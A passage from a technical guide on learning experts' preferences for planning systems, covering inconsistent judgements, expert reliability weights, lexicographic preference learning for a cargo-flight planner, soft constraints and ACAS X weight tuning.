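The software should record its prediction for each of the ten random pairs before the dispatcher answers, so that the team can also train on the answers without invalidating the accuracy check. With three dispatchers, this gives 30 predictions. If 24 are correct, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is roughly 65% to 95%, which is narrow enough to reveal a serious fault but too wide to measure a small improvement.

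## Handling inconsistent and conflicting judgements

A team that shows some pairs of plans to the same dispatcher more than once, and others to several dispatchers, will find contradictions. A dispatcher may pick the on-time plan in one session and the late plan in the next, or two dispatchers may disagree about the same order. The reason for the conflict determines whether the team should correct the answers, pool them or keep them apart.

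### Four causes and a test for each

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The dispatcher misreads an arrival time | Repeat the pair |
| Change of mind | After seeing several tiring schedules, the dispatcher starts to value crew rest more | Check whether repeated answers all shift the same way, and look for cycles |
| Missing information | One dispatcher knows that an airfield often has fog, but the screen doesn't show it | Ask for a reason, add the information and repeat the pair |
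| Different values or practice | One dispatcher counts an hour's delay for twice as much as a colleague does | Discuss the pair with the same facts in front of everyone |

If a dispatcher with stable preferences judges the same comparison twice and reverses their answer, one of the two answers was a slip, equally likely to be the first or the second. Reversals should therefore go in both directions. If a dispatcher reverses six answers and all six now favour the more punctual plan, slips alone would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time. The dispatcher has probably changed their mind, and the team should ask which answers they stand by.

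**Cycles.** A dispatcher who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has given answers that no set of scores can reproduce. Slips cause some cycles. If the dispatcher answers any pair wrongly with probability e, the answers for three plans form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), and a repeated pair gets a different answer with probability 2e(1 − e), so the cycle rate should be about half the rate of changed answers. If dispatchers change 18% of their answers on repeats, slips should produce about three cycles in 30 sets of three plans. Slips alone would produce seven or more cycles less than 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that the dispatchers judge some pairs by punctuality and others by, say, crew rest.

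Pooled answers can also form a cycle even when every expert is consistent. Suppose three dispatchers rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to all the answers would give the plans equal scores, although no dispatcher considers them equal. The team should therefore look for cycles in each person's answers before pooling them.

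An expert's stated reason for a judgement can reveal information missing from the screen. Cagni and colleagues note that their specialists scored radiotherapy plans without the clinical information that was available when the original plans were made. But stated reasons are also unreliable. When asked again at least a month later what most needed improving in each plan, the oncologist chose the same one of five options for 28% of plans and the physicist for 46%. The team should treat a stated reason as tentative and check it by adding the missing information to the screen and showing the pair again.

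If two dispatchers discuss a case and still disagree, even though they have the same facts and understand each other's reasons, they probably differ in values or practice. Each should write down an answer privately before and after the discussion, because a junior dispatcher may give way to a senior one. Westin, Borst and Hilburn warn in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that when studies collect answers from groups, groupthink can make air traffic controllers look more alike.

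### How often specialists repeat their own answers

The closest evidence to a dispatcher's task comes from *Clinical validation of a graphical method for radiation therapy plan quality assessment*, in which three radiation oncologists from different hospitals compared 20 pairs of plans and chose one plan from each pair. Four of the pairs appeared twice, with the plans' positions swapped. One oncologist chose the same plan both times in two of these four pairs, another in three, and the third in one.

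Pathology studies cover many more judgements, although the specialists assign a diagnosis rather than choose a plan. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists decided twice whether tumour samples exceeded two cut-offs for the protein PD-L1. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice, six months apart.

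| Specialists and task | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three oncologists, better of two very similar plans | Within about three hours | 6 of 12 |
| One oncologist, plan score from 1 to 7 | At least a month | 40% |
| One physicist, plan score from 1 to 7 | At least a month | 52% |
| The same oncologist, plan in one of three quality classes | At least a month | 71% |
| The same physicist, plan in one of three quality classes | At least a month | 89% |
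| Pathologists, protein above a 1% cut-off | One day | 96% |
| Pathologists, protein above a 50% cut-off | One day | 91% |
| Pathologists, invasive breast cancer | Six months | 92% |
| Pathologists, benign but abnormal breast tissue | Six months | 53% |

The rates depend heavily on what the experts are asked. The result of six out of twelve, which looks no better than guessing, came from repeating pairs in the cases with the most similar plans, chosen so that the oncologists would not recognise the repeats. The oncologists were much more consistent when they rated individual plans as good, admissible or not admissible, although consistency was easier there, partly because they rated more than two-thirds of the plans "good". A team that wants to know how reliable its dispatchers are on ordinary orders should repeat ordinary pairs as well as close ones.

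People are also less consistent when their preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared answers from a language model and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where they had first called one answer "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on pairs with a strong preference. A team with a few hundred judgements has too few to discard the slight preferences, but it can give them less weight.

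Whether experts count as consistent also depends on which parts of their answers have to match. In an earlier air traffic project, controllers received computer advice on how to keep two aircraft apart. Some of it secretly replayed their own past solutions, which they rejected almost 25% of the time. Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) tested whether inconsistency explained these rejections in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*. They had nine trainees and five experienced controllers solve the same conflict four times, and disguised the repeats by mirroring the maps and placing other scenarios in between.

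Only three participants turned the same aircraft in the same direction in at least three of the four runs. But eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned passed in front of the other one or behind it. So a controller who turned different aircraft each time could still be following one rule. Similarly, two dispatchers who choose different flights may both be trying to give the crew a full night's rest. The team should check for a shared aim before treating the dispatchers' answers as conflicting.

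The follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn also tested whether controllers distrusted automation or lacked information on the display, but found clear support for neither explanation. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, whether the instructions attributed it to a person or a computer. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so accepting a plan is weak evidence of preferring it.

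### Giving each expert a reliability weight

Instead of investigating every contradiction, a team can let the software estimate how far to trust each expert. The usual method adds one number, a_k, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(expert k prefers B over A) = σ(a_k × (R_B − R_A)).

Here R is the score from a reward model that all the experts share, and σ converts the result into a probability, as before. If plan B scores 2 higher than plan A, the weight has the following effect:

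| Weight a_k | Probability that the expert prefers B | How the model treats the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Reliable |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | Often wrong when plans are close |
| 0 | 0.50 | Uninformative |
| −1 | 0.12 | Consistently reversed |

The software learns each expert's weight and the reward model together. An expert's weight tends to rise when they choose the plan with the higher score, and falls when they choose the other plan. The change is larger when the scores are further apart and the answer is more surprising. Experts with larger weights have more influence on the scores.

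Another model gives expert k a probability q_k of reporting the answer implied by the shared scores, and a probability 1 − q_k of reversing it:

P = q_k × σ(R_B − R_A) + (1 − q_k) × σ(R_A − R_B).

With q_k = 0.9, the expert picks the worse plan about 10% of the time, even when it is far worse. This suits careless clicks, while the a_k model suits experts who struggle mainly with close pairs.

### TriTrust-PBRL

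*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriTrust-PBRL, a version of the a_k model for preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL). Each expert's weight can be positive, close to zero or negative, and a negative weight reverses the expert's answers instead of discarding them. The method rescales the weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 1, and further reduces the influence of experts whose weights are near zero.

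At first, the reward model gives every plan a score of 0 and every expert has the same weight, so the first update is roughly a majority vote. Experts who agree with the resulting scores gain weight, which strengthens those scores, and experts who oppose them eventually get negative weights.

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a planner, using four simulated experts. Each expert answered 256 comparisons, and no two experts saw the same pair. A run counted as correct if the learned scores correlated above 0.5 with the true ones. The table gives the results of 200 runs for each group.

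| Simulated experts | Correct, starting from zero | Correct, starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A further experiment covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed experts in a group of ten. When reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, the method found the correct orientation of the reward in about 99% of runs. When the two were equal in number, its success was close to chance, and when reversed experts were in the majority, it learned an inverted reward.

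The next tests used three simulated robot tasks: opening a door, sweeping an object into a target and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Each task had three reliable experts and one whose judgements were either random or reversed. With a reversed expert, the sweeping robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The best competing method succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and a method that trusted all the experts equally had a success rate near zero. The cheetah trained with TriTrust-PBRL earned a reward of about 800, compared with at most 570 for the competing methods. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller with a random expert.

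A fourth task, walking, used five simulated experts and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons. With 500 comparisons from two reliable and three random experts, the walker earned a reward of 263. Replacing one random expert with a reversed one raised this to 533, because the software could learn from the reversed answers. With this second mix of experts, TriTrust-PBRL eventually earned about 950, while the q_k model peaked at around 850 and became less stable.

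These results show that the method works when most experts share one reward and a minority answer at random or in reverse. Real dispatchers rarely do either, though one might reverse their answers by misunderstanding which button means "better". Hosseini and colleagues also acknowledge that the competing methods were designed to catch individual wrong answers, not an expert who reverses every answer.

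### Why reliability weights are weak in a small pool

The a_k model depends only on the product of the weight and the score difference. Changing the sign of both leaves that product unchanged:

σ(a_k × (R_B − R_A)) = σ((−a_k) × (R_A − R_B)).

If two dispatchers always give opposite answers, the software can fit all the answers equally well by treating either one as correct and reversing the other's answers. The two choices lead to opposite planners, and more comparisons from the same two people cannot show which is right.

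With three dispatchers, the software follows the majority. Suppose two of them overlook that a certain cargo spoils in the heat, and the third takes it into account. If most of the comparisons concern this cargo, the third dispatcher may get a negative weight. The software then counts the third dispatcher's correct answers as evidence for the wrong ones. If each dispatcher independently has a 20% chance of being wrong about a kind of order, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time with three dispatchers and 2% with nine. Adding dispatchers helps less when they work for the same company, because their errors are not independent.

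A majority can override one expert's view with little change in overall agreement, as happened in the study of three oncologists. The software in that study scored plans using weights for different parts of the body. One set of weights reflected one oncologist's preferences and local protocol. The researchers calculated another set from the choices that at least two of the three oncologists had made. The new weights matched the first oncologist's choices less often and the other two's more often, but total agreement barely changed, from 45 to 46 out of 60. Since the oncologists came from different hospitals, the first may simply have followed a different local practice.

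A single weight also can't represent an expert who agrees with colleagues about most things but not everything. The dispatchers who weight an hour's delay at 1 and 0.5 both want punctual flights and little time in the air, but they give opposite answers about plans A and B. Both will look reliable if most questions have one plan that is better in every way, but if most involve trade-offs, one dispatcher's answers will look unreliable or even reversed. Active querying makes this problem worse because it favours questions with trade-offs.

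There may also be too little data to estimate each dispatcher's weight precisely. Suppose a dispatcher's true weight is 1, the team knows the correct scores, and the scores in every pair differ by 1. After 75 answers, the 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. Two equally reliable dispatchers could easily receive weights of 0.8 and 1.2 by chance, and the team would then wrongly give one more influence.

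A few pairs in which one plan is better in every way help establish the signs of the weights. Active querying would skip these pairs, but including five of them can reveal that a dispatcher has misunderstood the buttons. If both dispatchers answer all five correctly, the team can require both weights to be positive and investigate the remaining disagreement as a difference in preferences.

### Choosing which expert to ask

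The same weights can help a team decide who should answer the next question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the software knows each expert's error rate in advance. For each question, the software picks the expert whose answer is expected to improve the reward model most.

The most consistent expert isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose the team knows that plan B is better than plan A, but not whether the difference is 0.5 or 2, and considers both equally likely. An expert with a weight of 5 would choose B with a probability of 0.92 if the difference is 0.5 and nearly 1 if it is 2, so their answer gives 0.04 bits of information about the size of the difference. For an expert with a weight of 1, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.88, and the answer gives 0.07 bits. The less consistent expert's answer is more informative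 because their error rate depends more on how close the plans are. The more consistent expert is more useful for learning which plan is better.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) also accounts for differences in experts' knowledge and cost. Its software selects when to query an expert and which one to query, and it did better than the simpler strategies it was compared with. A company could use this approach to reserve a senior dispatcher's time for questions that a junior one can't answer reliably.

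An expert may also be better at some questions than others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) models each expert's skill as varying with the context, and selects the question and the expert together. In its experiments, this gave more accurate reward models than selecting only the question, selecting only the expert, or choosing both at random.

With only three dispatchers, choosing which one to ask each question saves little of their time, because the team will probably use all the hours that each can give. It also risks sending more and more questions to whoever agrees with the current reward model. The team should therefore decide in advance how many shared questions each person will answer. It can send some of the remaining questions about perishable cargo to the dispatcher who handles it most, as long as a colleague also answers a few of them.

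### Other ways to handle disagreement

**Averaging** takes no extra expert time and works well when the differences come from slips. If they reflect different values, the result may suit nobody. For example, an average lateness weight of 0.75 produces the earlier tie between plans A and B.

**Discussion to consensus** can uncover missing facts, but it takes a lot of expert time. A ten-minute discussion among three dispatchers uses half an hour of their time, enough for 15 comparisons at two minutes each. If they disagree about 10 of the 25 shared pairs, discussing all of them takes 5 of the 12 hours available. It makes more sense to group the disagreements by type and discuss one or two pairs from each group. Cagni and colleagues suggest that discussions within a department could reduce disagreement about radiotherapy plans, but they did not test this.

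**A senior adjudicator** settles disagreements quickly, but the planner then learns one person's preferences on the trade-offs where colleagues disagree. This is acceptable only if the company has authorised that person to set its standard. The adjudicator should not know who gave which answer, and should judge some pairs more than once, as the other experts do. The team should keep the original answers so it can later see how much the adjudicator changed them.

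**Separate reward models** preserve each expert's preferences, but each model has less data. With the earlier standard deviation of 1 for a single judgement, 75 judgements give a standard error of 0.12 for one dispatcher's weight. Pooling all 225 would reduce this to 0.07 if the dispatchers shared the same weight. Separate models work well when each dispatcher uses their own version of the planner. If everyone shares one planner, somebody still has to decide which model it follows.

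**A reward with explicit uncertainty** records the disagreement as a range. An hour's delay may count for anything from 0.5 to 1, rather than a fixed 0.75, and the software looks for a plan that does well across the whole range. Suppose plan D arrives an hour late after 42 flying hours. The dispatcher with a lateness weight of 1 scores it at −22, the same as their favourite, plan B. The dispatcher with a weight of 0.5 scores it at −21.5, the same as their favourite, plan A.

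An average weight of 0.75 would also select plan D. But if only A and B were available, they would tie under the average, while the range would show that the choice depends on whose preferences count. The planner could then show both plans to the dispatcher on duty. This takes some of the dispatcher's time whenever no plan suits everyone. Also, with only three experts, the range across the profession may be wider than the recorded one.

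## Adjusting a search-based or optimising planner

A team that has learned that its dispatcher considers an hour of lateness as bad as two flying hours still has to get this preference into the planner. Conventional planners search or optimise with hand-written code, which a company may be unwilling to rewrite. The team can instead use the preference to set the weights in the planner's objective, to add soft constraints to its problem description, or to rank its finished plans.

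### Three places for a learned preference

Changing the weights steers the search from the beginning, but only if the objective has a term for each preference being weighted. The route search in the Global Mission Scheduler (GMS), the cargo planner described earlier, counts only total time and a penalty for unfavoured rest bases. It has no term for lateness, so a learned lateness weight would have no effect.

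A soft constraint is a condition that the planner should meet if it can, usually with a penalty for failing. A team could add "the crew rests at a favoured base" and set the penalty equal to that for two hours of lateness. The planner has to support such conditions, and an engineer has to translate them into the planner's language. According to *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025), traditional task planners require this translation.

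Ranking finished plans needs no access to the planner, provided the planner can produce several plans for one problem. However, ranking can only choose among those plans. If a planner that favours short flights returns ten schedules that are all at least two hours late, ranking them by the dispatcher's preference for punctuality will select the least late one but will not produce one that arrives on time.

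### Why engineers should code hard constraints

A learned penalty is always finite, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose a reward model subtracts 10 points for exceeding the legal limit on crew hours and 1 point for each hour of lateness. A plan that exceeds the limit but reduces lateness by 12 hours then scores 2 points higher than a legal one. If the penalty were raised to 100 points, the illegal plan would still score higher whenever it reduced lateness by more than 100 hours.

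Comparisons cannot show that a condition is absolute. If a dispatcher rejects an illegal plan 30 times out of 30, the data are still consistent with a 10% chance of accepting the next one. Writing the condition as a rule in code requires none of these judgements, and an inspector can check the rule.

*Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) adds that designers often already know the hard constraints, which tend to stay fixed, while soft preferences vary between users and over time.

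It is difficult to decide which conditions are really hard constraints. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents, and found that people discover and refine both constraints and preferences as they plan. They recommend keeping both visible and editable throughout. For the delivery company, the legal limit on crew hours should be hard-coded, but "the cargo must arrive by Friday" may be negotiable when no aircraft is free until Saturday. The team should ask who has the authority to waive each condition. Any condition the dispatcher can waive should be a soft constraint or a setting the dispatcher can change.

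### How one choice reveals a priority

The cargo-flight study by Yaman and colleagues shows how to adjust a planner without changing its code. Their system, Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners (LEAP), learns an operator's preferences and uses them to influence the planner, GMS. It asks the operator about preferences directly, and it also shows alternative plans and asks which is better.

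LEAP first represented preferences as a lexicographic preference model, which ranks the features of a plan by importance. The model compares two plans on the most important feature and moves to the next one only if the plans tie.

These are the four plans GMS found for the flight from Norfolk to Djibouti:

| Plan | Hours late | Crew | Quality of rest stops | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Augmented | Reasonable | 41 |
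| 2 | 2 | Augmented | Preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | Augmented | Reasonable | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | Basic | Undesirable | 44 |

An augmented crew has extra members so it can fly longer without stopping. If operators prefer a basic crew when other things are equal, each plan is the best of the four on exactly one feature. An operator's first choice therefore shows their top priority. Someone who picks plan 3 puts lateness first, which leaves six of the 24 possible orders of the four features.

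Plan 3 wins on lateness alone, so choosing it does not show the operator's second priority. Yaman and colleagues nevertheless infer from this choice that lateness and crew type are the two most important features. Ranking the other plans would not help, because all four differ in lateness and this operator would rank them 3, 1, 2, 4 regardless of any other priorities. To find the second priority, the software has to show the operator plans that are equally late.

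### The CHARM algorithm

LEAP learns the order of features with an algorithm called CHARM. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008), in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, describe the method behind it:

1. Give every feature a rank of 1, the most important.
2. Take a pair of plans that the expert has compared, and find the features on which they differ. Among these, only the features with the best rank vote, each for the plan it favours.
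3. If the expert's choice wins the vote, change nothing. If it loses or ties, move each feature that voted against it down one rank.
4. Go through all the pairs repeatedly until the ranks stop changing.

For the operator who picked plan 3, the first pass works as follows:

| Expert's choice | Votes for it | Votes against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 3 over plan 1 | Lateness | Flying hours | Flying hours move to rank 2 |
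| Plan 3 over plan 2 | Lateness | Rest quality | Rest quality moves to rank 2 |
| Plan 3 over plan 4 | Lateness | Crew type | Crew type moves to rank 2 |

Flying hours also favour plan 2 over plan 3, but by then they have dropped to rank 2 and no longer count in this comparison. On the next pass, lateness alone predicts all three choices correctly, so the algorithm stops with lateness at rank 1 and the other three features at rank 2. If two new plans are equally late, those three features decide by majority vote until further answers from the expert separate their ranks.

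The algorithm learns quickly when the answers are consistent. With four relevant features, it can make at most six wrong or tied predictions before it finds the full order, because each such prediction moves at least one feature down and no feature drops below its true rank. In simulations with 15 features and between 2 and 20 comparisons, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues found that voting predicted new choices better on average than an earlier method that settled on a single order fitting the answers. After two comparisons, the earlier method's worst predictions were right only about 30% of the time, worse than guessing.

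Prior knowledge further reduces the number of possible feature orders. Nine features have nearly a million possible orders, counting those that ignore some features. If the team can sort the features into top, middle and bottom groups of three, only 646 remain. A dispatcher could probably do this sorting in a few minutes.

Slips are a serious problem, however. Suppose the same operator compares all six pairs of plans but mistakenly picks plan 1 over plan 3. No order of features fits all six answers, so the 2008 algorithm keeps moving features down until all four share the lowest rank, and it learns no ranking. An operator who slips on 10% of answers has a 47% chance of at least one slip in six. LEAP assumed a consistent expert. A team that cannot assume this should repeat some pairs and resolve the contradictions before learning from the answers, or use a model that tolerates errors. *Inferring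 Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes one that also ignores differences too small to matter to the expert.

### Trade-off trees

The expert who worked with Yaman and colleagues found strict priorities too rigid. If flying time comes first, a plan that saves five minutes in the air wins even if the cargo arrives days late. The expert wanted exceptions. For example, flying time might normally matter more than lateness, but the planner should ignore it when saving less than half an hour in the air would add more than 24 hours of delay.

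Yaman and colleagues added such exceptions with a trade-off tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that decides whether to use the normal order of features or skip the first one. The questions can test how much two plans differ on either of the top two features, or the better of their two values on each. LEAP learns the tree while the expert works, by showing a ranked list of plans that the expert can rearrange. If the expert moves a plan above one that is better on the most important feature but worse on the second, LEAP records the pair as an exception. A standard decision-tree algorithm then looks for conditions that separate the exceptions from ordinary cases.

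That algorithm can only place thresholds at values that appear in its data. If the expert's exceptions involved extra delays of 30 and 50 hours, it could not set a threshold of 24. The software could have used more comparisons to find the right value, but Yaman and colleagues found that experts usually had a number in mind and expected a long series of questions to frustrate them. The researchers therefore displayed the tree and let the expert change the thresholds directly. This saves a lot of time with a small pool of experts, although the team should still test each stated threshold on a few pairs of plans.

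Exceptions can also produce circular preferences. Under the rule above, consider three plans:

| Plan | Flying hours | Hours late |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40.0 | 40 |
| Y | 40.2 | 20 |
| Z | 40.4 | 0 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on flying time, because the extra delay is only 20 hours each time. But Z beats X, because X saves less than half an hour of flying and arrives 40 hours later. LEAP handles such cases by counting how many comparisons each plan wins and using the original order to break ties. Here each plan wins once, so the tie-break selects X, which is the kind of late plan the expert wanted to avoid.

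A weighted sum cannot produce such a cycle. With the dispatcher's weights of 1 for lateness and 0.5 for flying time, saving five minutes in the air justifies at most two and a half minutes of delay. However, a weighted sum always trades lateness against flying time at the same rate, whereas a tree can represent an expert who ignores small differences but cares a great deal about large ones.

### Nudging GMS without changing its code

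Learning the preferences was not the hardest part of the project. According to Yaman and colleagues, it was harder to make GMS act on them. They wrote a "nudge" for each feature, which changes either the problem that GMS receives or one of its settings:

| Priority | Nudge | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Require landing by the due date; if no plan exists, relax the deadline by six hours and try again | Input |
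| Crew type | Request the preferred crew; if no plan exists, request the other type | Input |
| Rest quality | Reduce the time penalty for stopping at the best bases | Setting |
| Flying hours | Set the time penalty at every stopover base to zero | Setting |

The lateness nudge adds a hard constraint, but it acts as a soft preference because the deadline moves whenever GMS cannot meet it. The last two nudges change the same part of the objective in incompatible ways, so LEAP can combine at most three of the four. It then sorts the resulting plans by the learned preferences. A single run can therefore use all three routes by changing the objective, adding a constraint and ranking the final plans.

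Because the code stays the same, this approach suits systems that have already passed certification. The company can also turn a nudge off if it causes trouble. But somebody has to understand the planner well enough to design the nudges. Yaman and colleagues understood GMS that well, and they suggest using machine learning to study planners whose workings are unknown.

They tested LEAP on five missions, using every possible priority order of the four features. For each order, they took up to ten of the best plans from LEAP and from unmodified GMS, then ranked them all together by that order. At first, LEAP applied only the nudge for the most important feature.

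In two of the five missions, few plans were workable, so LEAP produced the same plans as GMS unless flying time was the top priority. In the other three, a LEAP plan always ranked first, sometimes tied with a GMS plan, and LEAP's plans never ranked worse overall than those from GMS. The improvement was largest when flying time was the top priority and smaller when rest quality was, because GMS already favours good rest stops.

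Yaman and colleagues then combined several nudges on one mission, which they chose because it allowed many different plans. This usually improved the results further, except when flying time came first. In that case, the top plans saved minutes in the air but arrived extremely late. Ranking the plans with the expert's trade-off tree balanced flying time and arrival time better.

These tests show that the nudges can move GMS towards a given set of priorities, but not that operators preferred the plans. A program supplied the priority orders, and the same orders determined which plans were judged better. Yaman and colleagues mention evaluations with human experts but, for lack of space, report only the automated tests. A company that copied the method would need its dispatchers to compare the old and new plans without knowing which was which.

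### Soft constraints in a planning language

LEAP had to influence GMS indirectly because the planner had no way to represent most of the expert's preferences. Some planning languages can represent preferences directly. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a task by its starting situation, its goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects. Later versions also support soft constraints, called preferences.

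Narcomey and colleagues used this feature for a simulated robot that sets a table. The robot has to put every object in its place, which is a hard constraint. The software had to learn three soft preferences: whether the robot leaves containers such as cupboards open or closed, how many containers it uses, and the order of its tasks. Each possible combination of preferences gives a plan a cost, and the planner can look for the lowest-cost plan that still sets the table.

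The software shows the user ten pairs of robot runs and asks which run in each pair is better, with a "no preference" option. A neural network converts the ten answers into one value for each of the three preferences. Narcomey and colleagues simulated more than 2.6 million examples of users and their answers, and used 60% of them to train the network. A new user therefore answers only ten questions, but the team needs a simulator that can produce large numbers of plans and answers.

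The simulated users made mistakes at different rates, controlled by a number β. At β = 1, which the researchers call a typical level of noise, a user comparing two runs whose costs differ by 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. The table gives the share of users for whom the software identified all three preferences correctly. The baseline picks at random among the preferences that agree with all ten answers.

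| Mistakes in the answers | Neural network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 90% |
| Few (β = 10) | 65% | 53% |
| Typical (β = 1) | 22% | 7% |
| Many (β = 0.5) | 17% | 6% |

These figures come from a network trained on answers with a few mistakes, which worked better with noisy users than one trained on perfect answers. Training on more mistakes made it worse. Simple elimination beat the network when answers were perfect, but a single mistake can make elimination rule out the correct preferences.

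At a typical level of noise, ten answers were not enough for either method. A team with only a short list of possible preferences could skip the network and update the probability of each combination after every answer, as in active querying. It could keep asking questions until one combination was clearly the most probable.

Narcomey and colleagues did not test the method with real users. They also assumed that all three preferences mattered equally, so they did not address what the robot should do when two of them conflict, which is usually the important question for dispatchers.

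### Trade-offs for an aircraft collision avoidance system

Such conflicts arose on a larger scale in the development of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers wanted few near-collisions and few unnecessary alerts. A system that minimised only near-collisions would alert pilots too often to be useful.

ACAS X chooses its advice by weighing penalties, such as a large one for a near-collision, a small one for each alert and a harsh one for reversing earlier advice. Changing these penalties changes its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Testing one set of penalties took about 20 minutes of simulation on 512 computing nodes, so the engineers could not try every set. They needed a single score to guide their search, which meant deciding how much each aspect of performance should count.

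*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) describes a way to learn these weights from experts' comparisons. The engineers start with their own estimates of the weights, run the optimisation for a while, and ask experts to compare some of the resulting designs. The engineers then use the answers to update the weights and continue the optimisation. Lepird and two colleagues published the method the same year in a journal article, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization*.

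The update resembles the one for the Bradley-Terry model, but it uses a normal distribution instead of the logistic formula and has a separate probability for "no preference". It keeps a range of plausible weights, so it can handle contradictory answers. In a simulated test with three weights and an expert who made mistakes, it came much closer to the correct weights than a standard method based on linear programming, which did only slightly better than guessing.

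A small trial on ACAS X used only the rates of near-collisions and alerts, which the engineers had weighted at 0.99 and 0.01. After an expert chose among the first 50 designs, the weights became 0.51 and 0.49. The formula measures each rate against its own target, so these weights don't mean that the expert considered an alert as bad as a near-collision. But the change shows how far off an engineer's intuition about such weights can be.

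The full optimisation took several months, with eight penalties to adjust and twelve measures of performance. After several weeks, the engineers showed five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, a European air traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. They asked these groups which designs they preferred and invited comments. Lepird withheld the names of the measures because the trade-offs were sensitive. These are the five that the experts commented on:

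| Measure | Experts' comment | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than expected | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.00002567 | 0.00002566 |
| 2 | Better than expected | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.000002227 | 0.000002228 |
| 3 | Needs improvement | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | Needs improvement | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 12 | Needs improvement | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

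Lower results are better. The new weights came only from the comparisons, so their agreement with the comments is encouraging. Measures 3, 4 and 12 improved by about 6%, 8% and 3%, while the first two measures barely changed. Lepird cautions that the second stage began where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely anyway. The engineers didn't have the resources to repeat the optimisation with the old weights. The programme's sponsors were satisfied with the new designs, and the engineers used the method several more times.

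Five designs are also too few to determine twelve weights. There are only four independent differences among five designs, so comparing them can reveal only four independent combinations of the weights, however many people take part. The rest depends on the engineers' initial estimates. This may explain why the weight of measure 6, which nobody mentioned in their comments, rose almost sevenfold. Showing more varied designs would have helped more than asking more people about the same five.

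The method also pools the answers of regulators, manufacturers and pilots as if they all came from one person, which can hide conflicts between them.

The ACAS X engineers did not use weights to tune its traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any instruction to climb or descend. Instead, they found a fast way to test the alert settings, which let them map the designs that could not improve on one measure without getting worse on another. From this map they found a weakness in the alert logic, and correcting it improved every measure. A team should look for such improvements before using experts' time on trade-offs that may be unnecessary.

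### What small models can and cannot express

A priority order, a short tree or a handful of weights suits a small pool of experts because the software has little to learn. Identifying one of 24 orders takes at least five pairwise comparisons, even with correct answers and the best choice of pairs. A dispatcher has ample time for that many, and for repeats.

These models are also readable. If one wrongly puts flying time before lateness, a dispatcher can see the mistake at once, and the team can correct it without collecting another hundred judgements. PGPlanner's if-then rules, the landing model's three weights, and the targets and limits that clinicians set for treatment plans can be read and corrected in the same way.

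But a small model can learn only about the features it contains, and LEAP has four. It also handles exceptions only between the top two. If a dispatcher accepts a worse rest stop only when the cargo is perishable and the crew has had a light week, the team has to add that condition by hand.

Orders and weighted sums also assume that an expert can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that a single reward function cannot represent preferences that leave some outcomes unranked. A dispatcher may be unable to say whether a late medical delivery is worse than a stranded crew, but a model that scores both outcomes will still produce an answer. The planner should then show both plans and let the dispatcher decide.

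## Training a neural or language-model planner

To give a neural planner a learned preference, a team has to train it further or put the preference in its prompt. The planner's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, none of which stands for lateness or crew rest, so nobody can read and correct it by hand as a dispatcher can with a priority order of four features.

A team can train the planner in two main ways. It can fit a reward model to the experts' comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the planner write plans that score highly. Or it can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the planner on the comparisons themselves. Either way, the planner can still break a hard constraint, so the coded check has to cover every plan it writes.

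### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

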